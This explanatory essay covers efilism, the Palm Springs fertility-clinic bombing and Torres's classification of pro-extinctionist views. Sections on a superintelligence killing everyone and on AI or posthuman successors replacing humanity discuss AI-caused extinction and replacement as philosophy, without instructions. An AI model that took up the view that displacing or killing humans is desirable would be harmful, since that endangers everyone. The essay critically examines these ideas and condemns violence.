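According to Gizmodo, Mosher called the bombing a "dumbass act of violence" in his video the next day and said that he opposed even protesters, so he was "obviously against terrorists". He attributed such acts to lonely or despondent people who have little invested in their own existence. When the Long Beach Post asked him about an attack in the name of efilism, he replied that "all causes have bad advocates".

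Mosher said of Bartkus, "A guy named Guy, that's all I knew him as". The two may have encountered each other online, or Mosher may only have come across the name. No published evidence suggests that Mosher knew about the plan or had any part in it.

Mosher's videos may still have encouraged the bombing. Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of extremism at California State University, San Bernardino, told the Long Beach Post that Mosher "glorifies the very acts that he avoids". In an earlier video, Mosher had said that he wasn't advocating killing as a first option, and gave the reason "because I can't do it". That is some way short of a call to violence, but it is a poor reason to give, since someone in his audience may think he can.

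Antinatalists condemned the attack without such qualifications. The moderator of several Reddit forums, including r/antinatalism, called it "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting" and described the forums' philosophy as "explicitly one of non-violence". In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the moderator also said that people should make their own decisions about having children and hoped that the clinic would rebuild and reopen.

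Reddit banned r/efilism within hours of the bombing, according to Baxter. The New Republic attributes the ban to Reddit's policy on self-harm, but a Reddit spokesperson speaking to Gizmodo cited the rule against content that "encourages, glorifies, incites, or calls for violence". The company also removed copies of Bartkus's manifesto and recordings and took steps to stop people from uploading them again.

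The spokesperson didn't cite particular posts. The forum had its own rule against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects that its moderators adopted it partly to comply with Reddit's rules. Baxter found that by the next day someone had opened r/Efilism2, with a notice that its philosophy did not encourage violence. Another new forum, r/AbolishSuffering, called for life to become extinct as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

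### Influence and cause

The evidence that efilism influenced Bartkus is strong. He named it as his goal, quoted its founder, directed people to its forums and explained his choice of target in its terms. The public evidence that efilism caused the bombing, in the sense that he wouldn't have carried it out otherwise, is much weaker.

The evidence that Bartkus's beliefs influenced the attack is strongest for his choice of target. A suicidal and angry man with no objection to birth would have been very unlikely to choose an IVF clinic. But any antinatalist could see a fertility clinic as a symbol of procreation, so the target doesn't show that efilism in particular led him to choose it. Nor does it show that he would have harmed nobody if he had never heard of antinatalism or efilism.

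Park's history is another reason for doubt. Ding and colleagues report that he had been posting in an antinatalist forum for nearly a decade, and that relatives remembered "pro-mortalist" remarks from his high school years. According to the complaint, he first bought chemicals in October 2022, six years after some of the posts it quotes. In March 2025 he was still asking in the forum whether antinatalists near him might join protests or other events, and nobody replied publicly. If the allegations are true, he held these beliefs for years before he acted on them, so the beliefs alone don't explain why he acted when he did.

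The forum's size also shows that efilism doesn't turn most of the people who read about it into bombers. If Bartkus and Park were both among the roughly 12,000 members of r/efilism, they made up one member in 6,000. But efilism could still give a few people who are already suicidal or enraged a reason to involve others in their deaths. To test that in Bartkus's case, investigators would need to know whether he was suicidal before he found efilism, and how his posts and plans changed afterwards. His devices and accounts might show this, but the FBI has not published such a history.

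The New Republic blames economic insecurity, isolation and political failure for making such ideas attractive. But its figures describe Americans in general, and millions of people live under those pressures without attacking anyone. *Efilist Bombing*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, treats the attack as an isolated case and efilism as a low-risk movement with no intent to commit violence. Pozzoli, however, reports that several prominent efilists have excused violence or openly called for it.

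Levin didn't expect efilism to become mainstream. He worried more that news of the bombing would expose unstable young people to it and push some of them towards suicide.

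## Torres's classification of pro-extinctionist views

A month after the Palm Springs bombing, Torres argued in Truthdig that efilists are a small part of a larger problem. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley also want our species to disappear, so that machines or redesigned humans can take its place. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist, a term for anyone who thinks our species' extinction would be good, or better than its survival.

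This classification comes from Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023). Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, knows the Silicon Valley side firsthand, having spent about a decade as a transhumanist and longtermist before turning against both movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to change human nature radically, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

### Going extinct and being extinct

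In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Torres gives the example of a pandemic that kills everyone. One person might think this bad only because of the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short. Another might also think it bad because it would prevent the existence of everyone who would have lived later. The distinction is similar to that between dying and being dead, since someone can fear a painful death without minding no longer existing.

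The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that extinction could prevent 500 trillion future lives, assuming that humanity would otherwise last another ten million years with a steady population and lifetimes of a century. That is more than 60,000 lives for each person alive today.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes three main positions on human extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. People who hold an equivalence view think that nothing else would make it bad. The utilitarian philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, saw nothing bad in everyone choosing not to have children, even if humanity ended as a result.

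People who hold a further-loss view think Being Extinct is bad as well. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, had no objection to celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Torres's main example is Benatar, who accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but rejects a "killing-extinction".

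The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the deaths of the last 1% mattered far more, because only they would rule out all future people. On an equivalence view, the deaths of the last 1% are another 80 million deaths, terrible in the same way as the earlier ones.

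| | As the death toll rises | When the last person dies | If everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Worse | No further loss | Not bad |
| **Further-loss** | Worse | Suddenly much worse | Very bad |
| **Pro-extinctionist** | Worse, for most | Better | An improvement |

An outcome can be better than the alternatives without being good. Knutsson, for example, thinks that an empty world is the best possible one but would not call it good. Torres also stresses that almost no pro-extinctionists favour killing everyone, but names the Gaia Liberation Front, which considers humanity a cancer on the biosphere, as an exception. Efilists who would press the big red button are another.

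### If a superintelligence killed everyone

Torres then applies the three positions to a scenario in which an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, kills everyone on Earth within a week. Torres doubts that this will happen but wants to know why it would be bad.

On an equivalence view, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how people die out. If the machine instead persuaded everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that Benatar is right, humanity might fade away over 120 years and nothing bad would have happened. A violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe. It might involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If everyone died instantly and painlessly, the verdict would depend on whether death can harm someone who doesn't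 experience it, which is the question that divides Benatar from the efilists.

Someone with a further-loss view would regard even the peaceful version as a disaster. Longtermists have estimated that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day live in computer simulations across the universe, so on this view the deaths of eight billion people would be a tiny part of the loss.

But some of these theorists would first ask whether humanity had gone extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, count any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. If the superintelligence qualified, killing every human being would be a horrible catastrophe but not human extinction. Torres says it would be more like genocide than omnicide, the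 murder of everyone.

Most pro-extinctionists would welcome a peaceful human extinction. They would condemn a massacre and want to prevent it, but if it killed everyone, they would still think the world was better off without humans.

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres counts at least six types of human extinction, two of which differ in whether *Homo sapiens* can leave successors. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears completely and forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors, such as genetically modified humanoids or intelligent machines. Torres calls such successors posthumans.

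According to Torres, efilists, negative utilitarians and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want final extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Efilists and negative utilitarians want to end all suffering, so they must also prevent successors who would suffer. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", wants to protect nature, and human extinction would achieve little if intelligent successors went on destroying it. Other pro-extinctionists want posthumans to replace humanity. They would see final extinction as a tragedy because nobody would be left to settle the universe.

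Dietrich is an unusually frank advocate of replacement. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argues that the best thing for us and for the rest of life on Earth would be to develop intelligent machines "and then usher in our own extinction". *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea to the AI researchers Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994.

Torres associates replacement with a group of movements that they and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that superintelligence will transform the world), cosmism (a vision of expansion into space), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism. In Truthdig, Torres also includes accelerationism,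 which favours faster technological progress. The group is very broad, and some of the people in it, such as effective altruists who pay for malaria nets, may have no opinion about posthumans.

Torres accuses these movements of "sneaky language games" because they say they oppose human extinction when they mean only final extinction. The wording is ambiguous, but Bostrom and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's survival, have published their definitions. Finneron-Burns quotes these definitions in *'Humanity'* and rejects them. She argues that replacing people with machines that could do everything we do would still end humanity, and that this may matter to us because of the kinship we feel with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

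### Shiller, Page, Goertzel and Ord

Some people look forward to posthumans without wanting *Homo sapiens* to disappear. Torres uses "extinction neutralism" for the view that our survival won't matter much once posthumans exist. Torres thinks nearly all TESCREALists fall somewhere between this view and outright pro-extinctionism.

The philosopher Derek Shiller belongs at the pro-extinctionist end. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts from the common belief that it is wrong to benefit ourselves by harming future generations far more. He sees no good reason to treat benefits differently, so he concludes that we should also greatly improve future lives when we would sacrifice comparatively little. He argues that if we could build artificial creatures that had much better lives than ours and used resources more efficiently, the kind thing would be to have artificial children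 instead of human ones.

Torres quotes Shiller's call to "engineer our extinction" without his limits on it. Shiller rules out force and suicide, wants extinction to happen through generational replacement or a gradual decline in numbers, and doesn't want to bar anyone from having human children. He also leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves. He is still a pro-extinctionist by Torres's definition, but his method is about as peaceful as Benatar's.

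The case against Google co-founder Larry Page is weaker. Torres quotes him as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The words come from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, recalls a conversation in which Page argued for this idea. The quotation is therefore second-hand, and it doesn't call for human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Both stories suggest that Page would not give humans priority, but neither shows that he wants them to die out, so neutralism fits him better.

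Torres treats the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a neutralist because he has suggested that "legacy humans" could live on among posthumans. Torres adds that these people might live in pens or as pets, but attributes only the phrase "legacy humans" to Goertzel. Goertzel's other remarks sound less indifferent. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, describes him as optimistic that superintelligence will benefit humanity. Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, reports that the benefits he imagines include people making any object they want and fusing with superintelligent minds. Such fusion might well end *Homo sapiens*, but people would have chosen it for themselves.

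Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres admits that Ord never says our species should then expire. Ord's definition of humanity includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, so he need not regard the loss of *Homo sapiens* as the end of humanity. But people who change themselves gradually are in a very different position from people displaced by machines. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *unpicking extinction* accepts that gradual change might count as extinction in the taxonomic sense, but sees nothing bad in it.

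In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) extends the label even further to include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has signed up to have his brain preserved so that it can be uploaded to a computer. Torres thinks an upload would not be the same person, and therefore that uploading everyone would end the species. But Altman has made this arrangement only for himself, and he presumably expects to survive it.

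Torres also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, because he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. His answer shows that he values something above human survival, but the question was hypothetical, much like the big red button. He has also publicly warned that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone.

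It is unclear how many people favour replacement. Torres says the view is "closer to the mainstream" than to the fringe. They cite the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. They also cite a San Francisco symposium on a "worthy successor" to humanity, where the organiser said researchers from all the top Western laboratories were present. The Wall Street Journal essay excerpted on Slashdot calls indifference to our replacement "a niche position" with influential believers. The essay's description seems safer, because people can attend a symposium without agreeing with its host.

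### Competition for resources

Torres claims that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". Torres argues that posthumans would be in control and would have a good reason to get rid of humans, who would have become useless and would be using land, energy and materials that posthumans thought they could put to better use.

This is a serious worry on a single crowded planet, which is the case Shiller has in mind. The outcome is less clear if posthumans settle the galaxy, as many longtermists hope. Torres cites an estimate that the Milky Way could support 10⁴⁵ digital people per century. Suppose that posthumans kept eight billion humans alive, and that each human used as many resources as a trillion digital people. There would then be 8 × 10²¹ fewer digital people, a reduction of less than one part in 10²³. Posthumans who gave existing people even a slight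 claim to go on living could easily spare those resources. Posthumans who cared only about the total amount of happiness would still replace us, because they would value 8 × 10²¹ happy lives far more than eight billion.

Torres is therefore right about successors who maximise a total, but the prediction doesn't follow for successors who respect people's rights, and a longtermist can say that only the latter would be worth creating. The two views also differ in practice now. A neutralist has no reason to resist a law reserving the Earth for humans for ever, whereas Shiller's argument implies that such a law would be a waste. But the law would need people to campaign for it, and a neutralist has no strong reason to do so.

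Transhumanists also reply that new forms of life don't have to eliminate old ones. Ćirković (2026) makes this point in *The penalty of Adams* against the critic Adam Kirsch, who, like Torres, compares transhumanists with people who want humanity gone for nature's sake. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds did well alongside mammals. Ćirković says most transhumanists don't consider human extinction necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

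His examples show that coexistence is possible but are a poor guide to how likely it is. The other human species, such as *Homo erectus*, might be a closer comparison, and they are all extinct. Ćirković gives no survey to support his claim about most transhumanists, and Torres gives none for the claim about nearly all TESCREALists. Even if Ćirković is right about what transhumanists want, they could still help cause an extinction they don't want.

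### What happens to the animals

Classifying people by what they want for *Homo sapiens* groups efilists with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, even though the two want opposite things for all other animals.

| | *Homo sapiens* | Intelligent successors | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efilists** | Gone | None that can feel | Gone |
| **Voluntary Human Extinction Movement** | Gone | None | Flourishing |
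| **Shiller** | Gone | Yes | Possibly gone |
| **Extinction neutralists** | Gone or not | Yes | Varies |

Torres notes in passing that efilists want no life of any sort, but this goal also affects whether they want humans to disappear at all. If humanity vanished tomorrow, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement would have the world it hopes for, though not by the means it accepts. Efilists would not, because they want humans to end animal life first. Strictly speaking, they think human extinction would be an improvement only if other sentient life ended too. Shiller also supports human extinction only if a condition is met, which is that better successors exist first.

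Shiller is closer to efilists than the table suggests. In a footnote, he describes a stronger thesis, that we should replace all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures, and finds it about as plausible. One of his reasons is that this would end the immense suffering of wild animals. He differs from efilists mainly because he thinks happy lives are worth creating.

Final extinction isn't quite what efilists want either, because it rules out any successor to humanity, and an efilist would have no reason to object to an unfeeling machine that outlived us and kept the planet free of sentient life. Torres's categories work well for describing what a view would mean for the human species. Asking what its holders want for all sentient beings is more useful for understanding why they hold it and what else they might be willing to destroy.

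### Torres's own view of extinction

Torres has sometimes sounded more relaxed about extinction than in their June 2025 Truthdig article, where they wrote that our species should "survive and flourish" and urged readers to "oppose pro-extinctionism in all its forms". In July 2023, Andrew Anthony reported in The Observer that Torres did not want to promote human extinction, but held that it would not be inherently bad if it came about without violence, for instance through falling birth rates.

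These statements are consistent, because someone can think that voluntary extinction would not be bad and still deny that it would be better than survival. Torres takes roughly this position in the bioethics paper, describing themself as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications" and not a pro-extinctionist.

Still, an equivalence theorist seems to have little reason to oppose the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which only tries to persuade people not to have children. Torres could point to the misery of the last generations, who would have nobody younger to look after them. Because of this problem, Benatar allows that creating some new people might be justified so that humanity could phase itself out. But this objection would not apply to a movement that managed the decline well.

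The better explanation is that Torres is only partly an equivalence theorist. In a footnote to the same paper, they express sympathy for some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism", which would give them a reason to want the species to continue. They are also "somewhat sympathetic" to the main arguments for pro-extinctionism, which appeal to the nature of existence, the amount of misery in the world and the damage people do to the environment. Torres agrees with efilists that suffering counts for more than happiness, but not that happiness counts for nothing.
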